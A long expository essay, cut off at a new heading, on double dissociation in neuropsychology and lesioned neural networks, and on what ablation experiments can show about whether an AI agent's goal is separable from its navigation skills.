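The scores in the table are averages over many lesions, whereas a patient has only one brain injury. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, therefore examined how the effects varied among individual lesions of equal size. Damage to the direct pathway mostly impaired abstract words, and damage to the clean-up pathway mostly impaired concrete ones. But Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), summarising his results in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. Which deficit appeared could depend on which connections were lost.

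This is a problem for conclusions drawn from single patients. If one in 50 injuries to some pathway reversed the usual deficit, one reversal among a few dozen patients with damage to that pathway would not be very surprising, and researchers would want to publish that case most. A theorist who compared that patient with a typical one would find a double dissociation, even though both patients had damage to the same pathway.

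CAV is probably not such a case. He also did better with abstract words than concrete ones when matching spoken words to pictures, which does not involve reading. This suggests that the damage was in the system for meaning, where the model has its clean-up units, rather than in the pathway from letters to meaning. His reading scores alone would not have distinguished between damage in these two places.

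*Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?* (Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut, 2011) recommends giving the same tests to a series of patients and keeping the individual scores. A single case provides no estimate of how much patients vary. With two contrasting series, researchers can check whether the difference between the groups is larger than the variation within each. In one study it describes, researchers screened 50 people with the same broad type of language disorder for a particular dissociation and kept only 10. When an injury is rare, researchers often have to study one person. Researchers who ablate a network can repeat the experiment as often as they like, so they have less excuse for reporting only the most striking lesion.

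### A network with fewer parts

Plaut and Shallice built their network with a separate group of clean-up units, which might have made a division of labour likely. Malharin and colleagues tried to reproduce the double dissociation in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units. Its 51 letter units connect directly to 113 meaning units, and every meaning unit connects to every other. Only these recurrent connections, which circulate activity within the meaning layer, can refine a rough meaning.

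They trained ten networks, each from different random starting weights, on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. The networks learned the concrete words faster, so the researchers stopped training when the networks performed equally well on both kinds. They then copied each network ten times to make 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at one of the two sites.

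Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the simulated patients did worse on concrete words. It made little difference which of the ten original networks a patient came from. Damage to the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases, which occurred when the damage was slight. So the simpler network reproduced Plaut's finding of opposite deficits at one site but not at the other.

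These deficits are not quite the same thing as CAV's and PW's. The network has no speech output, so Malharin and colleagues measured how far the activity of the meaning units was from the correct pattern:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{113} (t_i - y_i)^2}$$

Here $t_i$ is the correct value for feature $i$ and $y_i$ is the value that the damaged network produced. They counted a patient as worse on whichever kind of word had the larger average distance, however small the difference, and did not require one patient to do better than another on each kind of word. The measure may also exaggerate deficits for concrete words. If damage set every feature to zero, the distance from the correct pattern would be about 4.2 for a word with 18 features and about 2.2 for a word with five, though the network would have lost both meanings completely. This could explain part of the one-sided result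 for the recurrent connections and some of the reversals after damage to the letter connections. It cannot explain why damage to the letter connections usually affected abstract words more, since any such exaggeration would make the deficits for concrete words look larger.

### A dispute about the word "module"

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts the results of Plaut and Shallice's simulation but sees no conflict with the traditional inference. The two sites contribute to different degrees to reading the two kinds of word, so damaging them should have opposite effects. In his view, the only disagreement is over whether to call the sites modules. Fodor's modules are innate, hard-wired and closed off from information elsewhere in the mind, while the psychologist Max Coltheart defined modules without requiring any of those properties. Bullinaria suggests that researchers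 describe what their models do and avoid the word "module".

He is right that much depends on the definition of "module". In the looser sense, the clean-up units might qualify as a module for refining meanings. They would still not be a module for concrete words, so the conclusion that the patients' scores seemed to support would still be wrong.

Bullinaria's reply also doesn't explain how equally large lesions at a single site can have opposite effects. The small size of the networks may be responsible. Plaut and Shallice's direct pathway runs through only ten intermediate units, and in the simpler network each word switches on at most four letter units, so losing a few connections can make the network misread a particular word. Bullinaria and his colleague Nick Chater had argued that such chance effects disappear in larger networks.

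The average difference between the sites is less likely to be an accident. When damage to two sites reliably has opposite effects, the sites very probably divide the work in some way, but the effects do not show what each site does. Someone who knew only the reading scores would probably have labelled the clean-up units "concrete words". Even researchers with full access to the networks explain the division differently. Plaut and Shallice think that concrete words depend on clean-up because their many features engage it strongly. Malharin and colleagues tentatively suggest that concrete words share so many features that the network confuses them easily, and that the recurrent connections keep them apart.

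The same mistake is possible with an agent's goal. Imagine an agent that collects coins and, after an ablation, collects gems instead but still avoids walls as well as before. The ablation might have removed the part that made coins its goal. Or it might have damaged a part that sharpens the agent's vision, if telling a coin from a gem takes finer vision than seeing a wall. Making the coins and gems look very different would help decide between these explanations. An agent with blurred vision should go back to collecting coins, while one whose goal had changed should keep collecting gems.

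## Regular and irregular words: network size, frequency and chance

English speakers form most past tenses by a rule, as in "walked", but have to learn exceptions such as "went". Spelling has exceptions too, since "pint" does not rhyme with "mint". Brain damage can affect regular and irregular words differently. Bullinaria describes a patient, KT, who read every regular word correctly but only 47 per cent of irregular ones. KT could also read invented words, which nobody can have memorised. Another patient, WB, read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Max Coltheart and others inferred that people read with two systems, one that applies rules and one that looks up whole words.

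A single network can learn both regular and irregular words. If damage to such a network could produce a double dissociation, then a double dissociation would be weaker evidence for two separate systems. Most of the networks tested had just one layer of hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, so they lacked the separate clean-up units of Plaut and Shallice's reading network.

### Small networks can lose either kind of item

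*Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) uses an artificial version of the problem. The network had to copy a string of eight ones and zeros, unless the first four digits were all the same. In that case it had to flip the last three, so 11110101 became 11110010. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. The network had 16 hidden units, twice as many as the task required.

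Bullinaria and Chater then damaged the trained network in various ways and counted its errors:

| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50% | 25% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50% |
| Removing another connection | 41.5% | 0% |
| Scaling all weights by the same factor | 0% | 96.9% |

Removing each of the two single connections in turn produces a crossover double dissociation. Without the first, the network copies nearly all the rule strings but gets half of the exceptions wrong. It makes no mistakes on the exceptions when the second is removed, but fails on two-fifths of the rule strings. Scaling all the weights evenly harms performance only on the exceptions.

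Bullinaria and Chater thought that the few units with large effects performed no identifiable function on their own. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained 20 networks on the same task, removed each hidden unit in turn, and found clearer functions for some units. On average, about five of the 16 units mattered more for the exceptions and four mattered more for the rule. In the one network they examined in detail, ten units each responded to a single digit of the input, and removing any of these mainly harmed performance on the rule strings. Three other units responded specifically to exceptions, and removing them mainly harmed performance on the exceptions. The last three had no clear role, and the network performed well without them.

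The double dissociation in this network therefore reflected a real difference in function, but between individual units. However, the errors caused by removing a unit did not reliably show what that unit did. In another network, which judged logical arguments, removing one unit caused errors only on problems containing "if … then". The unit also responded to "not both … and", but other units could evidently handle those problems without it.

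### Items learned last are lost first

The results in small networks depend on which unit or connection the researcher happens to remove. Larger networks behave more predictably because of how they learn.

Training a network on one word changes weights that it also uses for other words. Bullinaria illustrates this with a partly trained reading network and the word "tint". Extra training on "dint" reduced the network's error on "tint", because both words need the same pronunciation of "-int". Training on "pint" increased the error, and training on "comb" made little difference. Training on regular words therefore helps the network learn other regular words, but makes it harder to learn irregular words with similar spellings. Frequent words also have an advantage, because the network adjusts its weights for them more often.

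Learning does not stop as soon as an answer is correct. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total $S$, and its output is

$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-S}}$$

Suppose the target output is 1 and anything above 0.9 counts as correct. The output becomes correct when $S$ passes about 2.2, but further training still increases $S$, in smaller and smaller steps. An item the network learns early will therefore usually finish further above the threshold than one it learns late.

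Removing connections tends to move $S$ back toward zero. For example, if one item has a total of 8 and another has 3, the undamaged network gets both right. Damage that cuts each total by 40 per cent leaves 4.8 and 1.8, and the network now gets only the second item wrong. Irregular items are usually near the threshold, so they fail first. Bullinaria found this order whether he removed hidden units, removed connections or reduced all the weights. Random noise in the weights changed the totals randomly instead of shrinking them, but the items nearest the threshold still tended to fail first.

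A network like this shows a single dissociation, with regular items surviving damage that destroys irregular ones. This pattern resembles KT's, and a reading network that Bullinaria built also made KT's kind of mistake, pronouncing irregular words as if they were regular. The single dissociation does not reproduce WB's difficulty with invented words.

### How large a network has to be

For the smooth decline in $S$ to occur, no single unit can supply too much of the total. Bullinaria measures this with a contribution ratio, which is the input from one unit divided by the total input from all of them:

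$$C_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}\,a_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}\,a_k}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to output unit $i$. The ratio can be greater than 1 because some contributions are negative. If three units contribute 5, −4 and 1, the total is 2 and the first unit's ratio is 2.5. Removing that unit changes the total to −3 and reverses the answer.

Bullinaria calculated 10,000 of these ratios in each of two networks that had learned the same task. In the network with 100 hidden units, very few ratios were greater than 1. In the network with 30, many contributions were much larger than the total they belonged to, so removing a single unit could change the output greatly, which can harm regular or irregular items depending on the unit. As he and Chater made their networks larger, the lesions that selectively harmed regular items disappeared, and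 only the single dissociation remained.

The networks had to be surprisingly large for this to happen. Bullinaria estimates that they need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum for the task, whereas the network with 16 hidden units had only twice the minimum. Having many units also does not guarantee that processing is spread widely, because a few may still supply most of the input to an output unit.

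### Marchman's opposite result

Virginia Marchman reported the reverse pattern in *Constraints on Plasticity in a Connectionist Model of the English Past Tense* (1993). She randomly lesioned networks before and during their training on English-like verbs. The networks learned the irregular verbs quickly, and damage hardly affected their performance on these verbs, but regular verbs became increasingly vulnerable. She concluded that general damage can cause a selective deficit in a system without separate parts for rules and memorised exceptions.

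Bullinaria agrees that general damage can do this but thinks the deficit had little to do with regularity. Marchman presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. This was reasonable, since irregular verbs include many of the most common words in English. But frequent items end up far from the threshold, and a large enough difference in frequency can outweigh the advantage of following a rule.

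He showed this in a network with 100 hidden units that learned four sets of items, one for each combination of frequent or rare and regular or irregular. The frequent items appeared 20 times as often as the rare ones. Among items of equal frequency, the regular ones were more robust to damage. But the network learned the frequent irregular items before the rare regular ones, and some amounts of damage spared the former while harming the latter.

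This is a convincing explanation of how Marchman's result could arise, though Bullinaria tested it in his own network instead of retraining Marchman's with equal frequencies. Marchman's networks also differed from his in that they continued to learn after the damage and had only 45 hidden units. Bullinaria acknowledges that both differences can affect which items are impaired.

The same difficulty arises with patients, because irregular words in real languages tend to be common. Mary Hare and Jeffrey Elman found that rare irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of use over time, while common ones survive. The ordinary irregular verbs that a psychologist uses to test a patient are therefore usually common words too.

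### Crossovers in distributed networks

The opposing effects of frequency and regularity can produce dissociations in both directions. Bullinaria trained networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, a small amount of damage mostly harmed regular items, and a large amount mostly harmed irregular ones.

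When there is only one kind of damage, the result is the familiar resource artefact, because the lightly damaged network still does better on both kinds of item. In *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, Bullinaria sees no conflict between such cases and the usual inference from double dissociation.

Bullinaria then found, to his surprise, that removing hidden units and removing connections changed the two scores at different relative rates. Some pairs of damaged networks therefore showed a true crossover, with one network ahead on regular items and the other ahead on irregular ones. The proof that a single resource cannot produce a crossover does not apply here, because a network that has lost units and one that has lost connections cannot be ranked by amount of damage.

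This crossover occurred in a network in which each unit had little influence, so it can't be attributed to small network size. But it requires a delicate balance between frequency and regularity, which Bullinaria found by varying the frequency ratio over five orders of magnitude. He suggests that languages may naturally come close to this balance, since irregular words survive only if they are common. This may not explain the dissociation in any particular pair of patients.

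An earlier model used only one kind of damage but allowed it to act in either direction. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, wanted to meet two conditions that Shallice had set for a convincing counterexample. The first was that no single neuron should have much influence on the output. The second was that nobody should choose the damaged neurons by a complicated procedure designed to produce the dissociation. Their network drew either a spiral or a loop by feeding its recent outputs back into itself:

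$$x_{n+1} = \lambda\,x_n\,(1 - x_{n-1})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the feedback. Plotting each value of $x$ against the next gives a spiral if $\lambda$ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. Suppose the network uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that weakens the feedback by 5 per cent reduces 2.05 to about 1.95, so the network can still draw spirals but not loops. Damage that strengthens it by 5 per cent raises 1.95 to about 2.05, so the network can still draw loops but not spirals.

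Ganis and Chater spread each step of this calculation over a group of units, so that no individual unit mattered much. Both tasks use all of the groups, yet they doubly dissociate, because damage can either strengthen or weaken the feedback, and each change improves conditions for one task and worsens them for the other. However, the example is less natural than it first appears, because removing connections at random from a very large network would nearly always weaken the feedback. Damage would strengthen it only if it fell mainly on inhibitory connections, which might happen if they were grouped together or if a chemical change affected them in particular.

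### One network, 1,065 lesions

A double dissociation can also come from chance differences between lesions of the same kind and size. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses. Its vocabulary included 26 irregular nouns, such as "mouse", and 122 irregular verbs. Before damage, the network was correct on 99 per cent of regular nouns, 97 per cent of regular verbs, 90 per cent of irregular verbs and 77 per cent of irregular nouns.

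Juola and Plunkett made 1,065 separate lesions in this one network, each removing a random 3 per cent of the connections. They then expressed each score as a percentage of the undamaged network's score on the same kind of word.

The scores on each kind of word formed a lopsided bell curve. Most lesions did moderate harm, but a few did very little and a few did a great deal. Harm to one kind of word was only loosely correlated with harm to the others, so some lesions left the network much better at regular verbs than at irregular nouns, and others did the opposite. Someone who saw only one lesion from each extreme would find a double dissociation, even though both lesions came from the same distribution. Such pairs were easy to find for most combinations of word types. Regular and irregular verbs were a partial exception, since hardly any lesions severely impaired regular verbs while leaving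 irregular ones nearly intact.

Some lesions improved a score, presumably by removing connections that had been causing errors. The proof about crossovers assumes this cannot happen, so it does not strictly apply to this network either.

The results for irregular nouns should be treated with some caution. The undamaged network got only 20 of them right, so each one was worth five percentage points. If a lesion had an even chance of spoiling each noun independently, the average score would be 50 per cent, but scores across 1,065 lesions would range from roughly 15 to 85 per cent. An extreme score could therefore result from which few nouns the lesion happened to affect, and not from their being irregular. Repeating the test would not reveal this, because a network of this type always produces the same output for the same input.

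This cannot explain the wide range of scores for regular verbs, of which there were more than 800. Those scores must have varied because some lesions removed more important connections than others, even though every lesion removed the same number. This suggests that the network was less distributed than Bullinaria would require. Juola and Plunkett also chose the stage of training at which the network made the most errors, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. Bullinaria could reasonably reply that the extremes would shrink in a larger, better-trained network. Juola and Plunkett's experiment does not test this, because all 1,065 lesions were in the same network.

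Their argument about selection does not depend on the size of the network. They imagine a neurologist who examines patients as they arrive in an emergency ward. Most head-injury patients have no interesting combination of symptoms, and the neurologist writes up the few who do. If one injury in 100 happened to spare irregular words and another one in 100 happened to spare regular words, a thousand injuries would supply about ten patients of each kind. Readers of the published cases would see two clear and opposite deficits without learning that about 980 other patients had neither.

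Ordinary significance tests may not detect the problem. Bullinaria and Chater compared errors on rule strings and exceptions in untrained networks with random weights. In 85 of 10,000 trials, a standard test gave the difference a probability of one in 10,000 or less, when about one such trial would be expected. The test treats every error as independent, but a network uses the same weights for many similar strings and tends to get them wrong together. With a different task, the same test found fewer dissociations than expected.

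Juola and Plunkett suggest that chance would also separate meaningless groups of words, such as those with an even number of some feature. A researcher can check for this by dividing the same words into arbitrary groups of the same sizes and counting how often lesions produce equally large differences between those groups. If they often do, a dissociation between regular and irregular words means little.

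### From small networks to large AI models

Large AI models have far more units than any of these networks, which should reduce the kind of accidents Bullinaria and Chater found. If each unit supplies only a small part of the input to the next layer, removing one at random should rarely have a large effect. Researchers can check whether this is so by calculating contribution ratios in a trained model. The calculation has to cover several layers, because a unit that adds little to one layer may still affect the final output by many routes.

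Size offers much less protection when researchers choose which units to remove. Suppose that 10,000 units feed one output, with 5,050 contributing 0.01 each and 4,950 contributing −0.01 each. The total is 1, and each contribution is only 1 per cent of it. Removing 100 units at random changes the total by about 0.1, because most of the gains and losses cancel, but removing 100 of the positive units reduces it to zero. This network meets Shallice's first condition, but a researcher who searches for the units with the greatest effect on a behaviour violates the second.

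Avoiding the search altogether is hardly practical, because random damage to a large network could miss modules that really exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network in which 100 units perform long multiplication, another 100 perform long division and 200 more serve both. A random lesion of 20 units would have less than one chance in a trillion of falling entirely within the multiplication units. Brain injuries are more likely to reveal modules if neurons with related functions lie close together, but an artificial network need not arrange its units that way.

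Researchers will therefore usually have to search for a part that controls an agent's goal, and the search creates the same selection problem as the emergency ward. Suppose they try 1,000 sets of units and keep the one that changes the goal most while harming navigation least. If the sets differ only by chance and their effects follow a bell curve, the best one will still typically be about three standard deviations above the average. The researchers should therefore run the same search on matched random ablations and compare the best candidate with the best of equally many random sets. They also need to test the chosen units in situations not used in the search.

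The effects of frequency are harder to anticipate. An agent that has practised avoiding walls at every step may do so by a wide margin but prefer coins to gems by a narrow one. Many kinds of damage would then change its destination before they affected its navigation, even if no part of the network were devoted to the goal. It would help to measure both margins before the ablation, and to compare the goal with a navigational skill that the undamaged agent performs by an equally narrow margin. Bullinaria's networks lost what they had learned last, but this may not hold for large models, which have many more layers and learn from far more varied material.

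Both halves of a double dissociation should also use the same type of intervention. If researchers change the goal by removing a direction from the activations but impair navigation by deleting units, the dissociation may come from the difference in method, as it did when Bullinaria compared lost units with lost connections. Steering can also mislead if researchers add a direction in one test and subtract it in another. The two changes could cause opposite deficits while acting on a single quantity that both tasks share, as stronger and weaker feedback did in the drawing network.

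## Which patterns of damage rule out a single process

Varying a single quantity, feedback strength, produced a crossover in the drawing network, because weaker feedback spoiled the loops and stronger feedback spoiled the spirals. To rule out such an explanation, researchers need a pattern of scores that a single quantity could not produce. In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) proposed reversed association, in which two tasks' scores move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others.

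Dunn and Kirsner objected to relying on dissociations because a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They also objected that the usual reasoning assumes each injury or experimental change affects only one process, an assumption they thought few psychologists still held. A reversed association does not require any score to stay normal, so it suits ablation experiments, where removing part of a network may well lower every score a little.

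### One process gives one curve

In Dunn and Kirsner's framework, each condition, such as a particular lesion, sets the efficiency $p$ of a process. If both tasks depend on that process alone, their scores are

$$t_1 = g_1(p), \qquad t_2 = g_2(p)$$

The argument assumes that $g_1$ and $g_2$ are monotonic, meaning that as $p$ increases, each score either never falls or never rises. The conditions can affect $p$ in any way, so researchers don't need to know how much each lesion harms the process.

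If neither score ever falls as $p$ increases, no two conditions can move the scores in opposite directions. As in the proof about resource artefacts, the condition with the higher score on task 1 must have the larger $p$, so it cannot do worse on task 2. If instead one score never falls and the other never rises, then by the same reasoning no two conditions can move the scores in the same direction. A single process can therefore produce pairs of conditions that move the scores in the same direction or pairs that move them in opposite directions, but not both. On a graph of one score against the other, all its points lie on a curve that either never falls or never rises.

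### An example with three conditions

Imagine an agent trained to collect coins in a maze that also contains gems. One score is the percentage of episodes in which it heads for a coin, and the other is how often it reaches whichever object it heads for. Researchers test it intact and after two different ablations:

| Condition | Heads for a coin | Reaches its chosen object |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 90 |
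| Ablation A | 70 | 80 |
| Ablation B | 60 | 85 |

Both scores are lower after ablation A than in the intact agent. If a single process affects both scores monotonically, they must therefore rise and fall together. The comparison between the intact agent and ablation B is consistent with this. But the first score is 10 points lower after B than after A, while the second is 5 points higher, so a single process of this kind cannot explain all three rows.

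A and B alone form a crossover. Henson (2011) explains in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* why a crossover does not rule out a single process if one measure may rise as the other falls. For example, a stronger attraction to coins might make the agent steer more carelessly. If the attraction were stronger after A than after B, the agent would head for coins more often after A but reach its chosen object less often. The intact agent rules out this explanation because it scores better on both measures than the agent does after A.

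Kadlec and van Rooij point out in *Beyond Existence* that a crossover is sufficient to rule out a single process if damage to that process can only lower both scores. The same assumption excluded a resource artefact for HM and KF. Ashby and Bamber (2022) prove in *State trace analysis* that a crossover is also necessary under this assumption. If no two conditions show a crossover, researchers can set $p$ equal to the sum of the two scores. A condition with a larger sum than another cannot be lower on either score, because it would then have to be higher on the other, which would be a crossover. A single process can therefore fit any set of scores that contains no crossover, including a single dissociation of any size.

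A perfect double dissociation can be weaker evidence than the untidy scores in the table. Suppose the intact agent scores 90 and 90, one ablation gives 90 and 60, and another gives 60 and 90. The scores cross over, but neither ablation lowers both, so there is no reversed association. A single quantity could explain the results if too little of it harmed one score and too much harmed the other, as in the drawing network.

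The differences also have to be reliable. If each percentage came from 100 episodes, the difference between 80 and 85 would have a standard error of about 5.4 points and could easily be chance. With 2,500 episodes per condition, the standard error would fall to about 1.1 points.

### Which explanations survive

Excluding a single process leaves several possibilities. Each task might have its own process, or the tasks might share one or both processes. The two processes might also vary independently, or they might be linked, so that the efficiency of one determines the efficiency of the other:

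$$p_2 = h(p_1)$$

Kadlec and van Rooij worked out which of these models could produce a reversed association under different assumptions. In the table, "excluded" means that a reversed association would rule out the model.

| Model | No restriction | Both scores monotonic | Scores and link monotonic | Scores and link all increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One process | Survives | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
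| Two independent processes, one for each task | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Two linked processes, one for each task | Survives | Survives | Excluded | Excluded |
| Two independent processes, one task uses both | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Two linked processes, one task uses both | Survives | Survives | Survives | Excluded |
| Two independent processes, both tasks use both | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
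| Two linked processes, both tasks use both | Survives | Survives | Survives | Excluded |

In the first column, a reversed association excludes nothing. This remains true if only one of the two scores is monotonic.

Dunn and Kirsner had claimed that a reversed association can occur only if the processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij gave a counterexample with two linked processes, although it contains a slip. They required both efficiencies to be zero or more and then set $p_2 = -p_1^2$, which is negative. The argument works if the link is instead

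$$p_2 = 1 - p_1^2, \qquad 0 \le p_1 \le 1$$

Suppose that the scores are $t_1 = p_1 + p_2$ and $t_2 = 2p_1 + p_2$. Each score improves with either process when the other stays fixed, and the link is monotonic because $p_2$ always falls as $p_1$ rises. Three conditions might then give these values:

| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
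| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.09 | 1.99 |

Both scores rise from the first condition to the second. From the second to the third, the score on task 1 falls and the score on task 2 rises, so the three conditions together show a reversed association. The gain in $p_1$ outweighs the loss in $p_2$ on both tasks between the first two conditions, but only on task 2 between the last two.

Two parts of a network might be linked if they competed for a fixed total, so that strengthening one weakened the other. Dunn and Kirsner regarded linked processes as indistinguishable from a single process, because one number determines the efficiency of both. Kadlec and van Rooij replied that two processes are still two even if one depends on the other. Their view seems more useful for ablation experiments, because a researcher may be able to break the link by damaging one part directly.

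No pattern in the table rules out any of the three models with independent processes, and only one of those models gives each task a separate process. In another, both tasks use both processes, as concrete and abstract words did in Plaut and Shallice's reading network. A reversed association between an agent's goal and its navigation would therefore show that more than one process was varying, but not that the goal and the navigation depended on different processes.

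### Counting parameters or counting systems

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, extends this reasoning to many conditions. Researchers plot one task's score against the other's, with a point for each condition. The points lie on a single curve if one parameter varies across the conditions, but can spread over an area if two vary independently. Bamber and Gregory Ashby argue that the method can show how many parameters vary, but not how many systems those parameters belong to.

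Ashby and Bamber illustrate the difference with a cannon on a level plain. Someone changes the angle of the barrel, the amount of gunpowder and the weight of the ball, and records how high the ball rises, how long it stays in the air and how far it goes. Two parameters describe every flight, the ball's initial vertical and horizontal speeds. But people could reasonably disagree about how many processes are involved. One might see a single process that follows Newton's laws. Another might see one process that sets the ball's speed and a second that sets its direction. A third might distinguish vertical motion, which gravity affects, from horizontal motion, which it does not.

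A single curve can also result from the choice of measurements. Height and time in the air both depend only on vertical speed, so plotting one against the other gives a single curve even though two parameters vary. Two of an agent's scores could likewise fall on a single curve because neither depends on the second parameter.

To make the argument precise, Ashby and Bamber define a single system as one in which any change to a parameter affects both tasks or neither. They then show that such a system can reproduce almost any pattern of scores. Let $s$ be the sum of two scores and $d$ the difference between them. Then

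$$t_1 = \frac{s + d}{2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{s - d}{2}$$

Here $s$ is the sum of the two task scores and $d$ is the first score minus the second. One could think of $s$ as overall ability and $d$ as a bias toward one task. Scores of 90 and 60 give $s = 150$ and $d = 30$, and reversing the sign of $d$ changes the scores to 60 and 90. Changing either $s$ or $d$ alone changes both scores, so this counts as one system.

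Ashby and Bamber's proof shows that such a model exists, but not that it explains any particular result well. The proof makes an exception for changes that alter one score and leave the other exactly the same, which would rule out a single system by their definition. In practice, no effect is hard to distinguish from a very small one. The exception is also unlikely to help much with densely connected networks, where most ablations will change most outputs at least slightly.

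Psychologists have disagreed about what to conclude when the points do lie on one curve. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, reanalysed data from nine papers on reasoning and 28 on how people learn categories, all of which other researchers had cited as evidence for two kinds of mental process. In one experiment, people judged whether arguments were valid, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, they relied more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on logic. The original researchers took this as evidence for a fast, intuitive process and a slower, deliberate one. But when Stephens and colleagues plotted how often people accepted each type of argument with time pressure against how often they accepted it without, the four points lay close to one rising curve. A single quantity, such as how strong each argument seemed,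 might therefore explain the results.

Stephens and colleagues concluded that many dissociations disappear under this stricter test. Ashby and Bamber object that nearly all the dissociations in the category-learning studies were single ones, which are compatible with a rising curve. Ashby and Bamber are right that the dissociations have not disappeared, but such dissociations are still poor evidence against a single varying quantity, as Stephens and colleagues argue.

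### Two curves from one learning network

Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, applied the method to artificial networks whose structure they knew. The networks had to predict a sequence of left and right flashes. In one version of the task, every third flash matched the flash two places before it, and in the other, it differed from that flash. The researchers used a simple recurrent network, which feeds its hidden units' activity back in at the next step, so it can use information about earlier flashes.

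The researchers trained some networks with a learning rate of 0.15 and others with 0.4, which makes larger changes to the weights after each error. They then plotted learning on one task against learning on the other at seven stages of training. The two rates gave separate curves, although the researchers had expected a higher rate only to move the networks faster along the same curve. A straight line through all 14 points explained 94.6 per cent of the variation, and adding the learning rate as a second predictor raised this to 98.1 per cent.

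Yeates and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had no feedback and only one layer of adjustable weights. This time a single line explained 99.4 per cent of the variation, and adding the learning rate made no significant difference. They concluded that state-trace analysis can detect different processes within what most researchers would call a single system. In the recurrent network, these processes might be learning in the two layers of weights and the effects of feedback.

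The result also fits Ashby and Bamber's view that the method reveals varying parameters, since both the learning rate and the amount of training varied. In the simpler network, a higher learning rate had much the same effect as more training, but in the recurrent network it also changed the balance between the two tasks. But the statistical test compared straight lines, so it is less direct evidence against a single rising curve than a reliable crossover between two points would be.

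### Mechanisms that overlap almost completely

Even if each task depends on something the other does not need, the difference may be tiny. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines two tasks that depend on the same mechanism except for one very small component each. Damage to either component could severely impair one task and leave the other intact. Chater compares this to food allergies. One person may be able to eat peanuts but not prawns, and another prawns but not peanuts, although everyone uses the same digestive system for both foods.

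For an agent, this objection applies differently to the two halves of the double dissociation. Finding a small component that affects only the goal would support Carlsmith's idea of a goal slot, since that idea implies such a component. But finding a small component that affects only navigation would reveal little about the rest of the agent's abilities. Most of the machinery for navigating might also help determine where the agent goes. Random ablations could provide some evidence about this. If most of them both changed the goal and impaired navigation, the two would probably share a lot of machinery, although the shared part might only be something basic such as vision.

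Chater also shows that two tasks can dissociate even when both normally depend on the same parts to the same degree. A right-handed person usually stands and uses their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If they injure that hand, they can still pick fruit with the other but cannot write properly. If they injure their legs, they can write sitting on a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The double dissociation comes from the alternatives available after the injury, not from how the person normally does the two tasks.

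Backup components could have the same effect in an AI model. An ablation might appear to spare navigation only because another part of the network took over the ablated component's role in navigation, while nothing took over its role in choosing the destination. Measuring how the other components' contributions change after the ablation would help detect this.

### When ablations improve a score

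The inference from a reversed association is only as strong as the assumption that the scores are monotonic in $p$. Some of Juola and Plunkett's lesions improved a score. This is compatible with the assumption, because an ablation can raise $p$ by removing something that was interfering with the process, and both scores could then improve together. The assumption fails when an increase in $p$ helps a task up to some point and harms it after that.

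Ashby and Bamber use a standard model of how people learn categories to show that changing one parameter can produce a reversed association. In their example, objects differ in two features, and the parameter $w$ is the share of attention that a learner gives to the first. In one task, only the first feature matters, so performance improves as $w$ increases from 0 to 1. In another, both features matter equally, so performance is best at $w = 0.5$. As $w$ increases from 0 to 0.5, performance on both tasks improves. Beyond 0.5, it continues to improve on the first task but declines on the second.

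This may be common in trained networks, because training tends to leave their internal quantities near values that work well. The three rows of scores for the coin-collecting agent could then have a simple explanation. Suppose that the later layers work best when the activity reaching them has its usual strength, and that the ablations change this strength in opposite directions:

| Condition | Strength of activity | Heads for a coin | Reaches its chosen object |
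|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation B | 80% of usual | 60 | 85 |
| Intact | Usual | 90 | 90 |
| Ablation A | 120% of usual | 70 | 80 |

Both scores peak at intermediate values of a single quantity, which accounts for all the results. The same could happen with a propensity such as risk aversion, which has to stay within a certain range.

More conditions can help distinguish this explanation from one with two processes. Researchers could vary the strength of each ablation, for example by shrinking the chosen activations only partway toward their average. If only one quantity varies, the points should still lie on one curve, though it may bend. Researchers could also combine the two ablations. If A and B push the same quantity in opposite directions, their effects should partly cancel, and both scores should move back toward 90. If they damage two separate processes, each score should usually be no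 higher under the combined ablation than under whichever single ablation lowered it more.

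## Skills that dissociate from one another inside AI models

It is easier to determine whether two capabilities can be separated than whether a capability can be separated from a goal, because tests of capabilities have correct answers. Researchers could show that an ablation ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves its grammar intact without having to work out what goal the model was pursuing.

### Four kinds of skill in six language models

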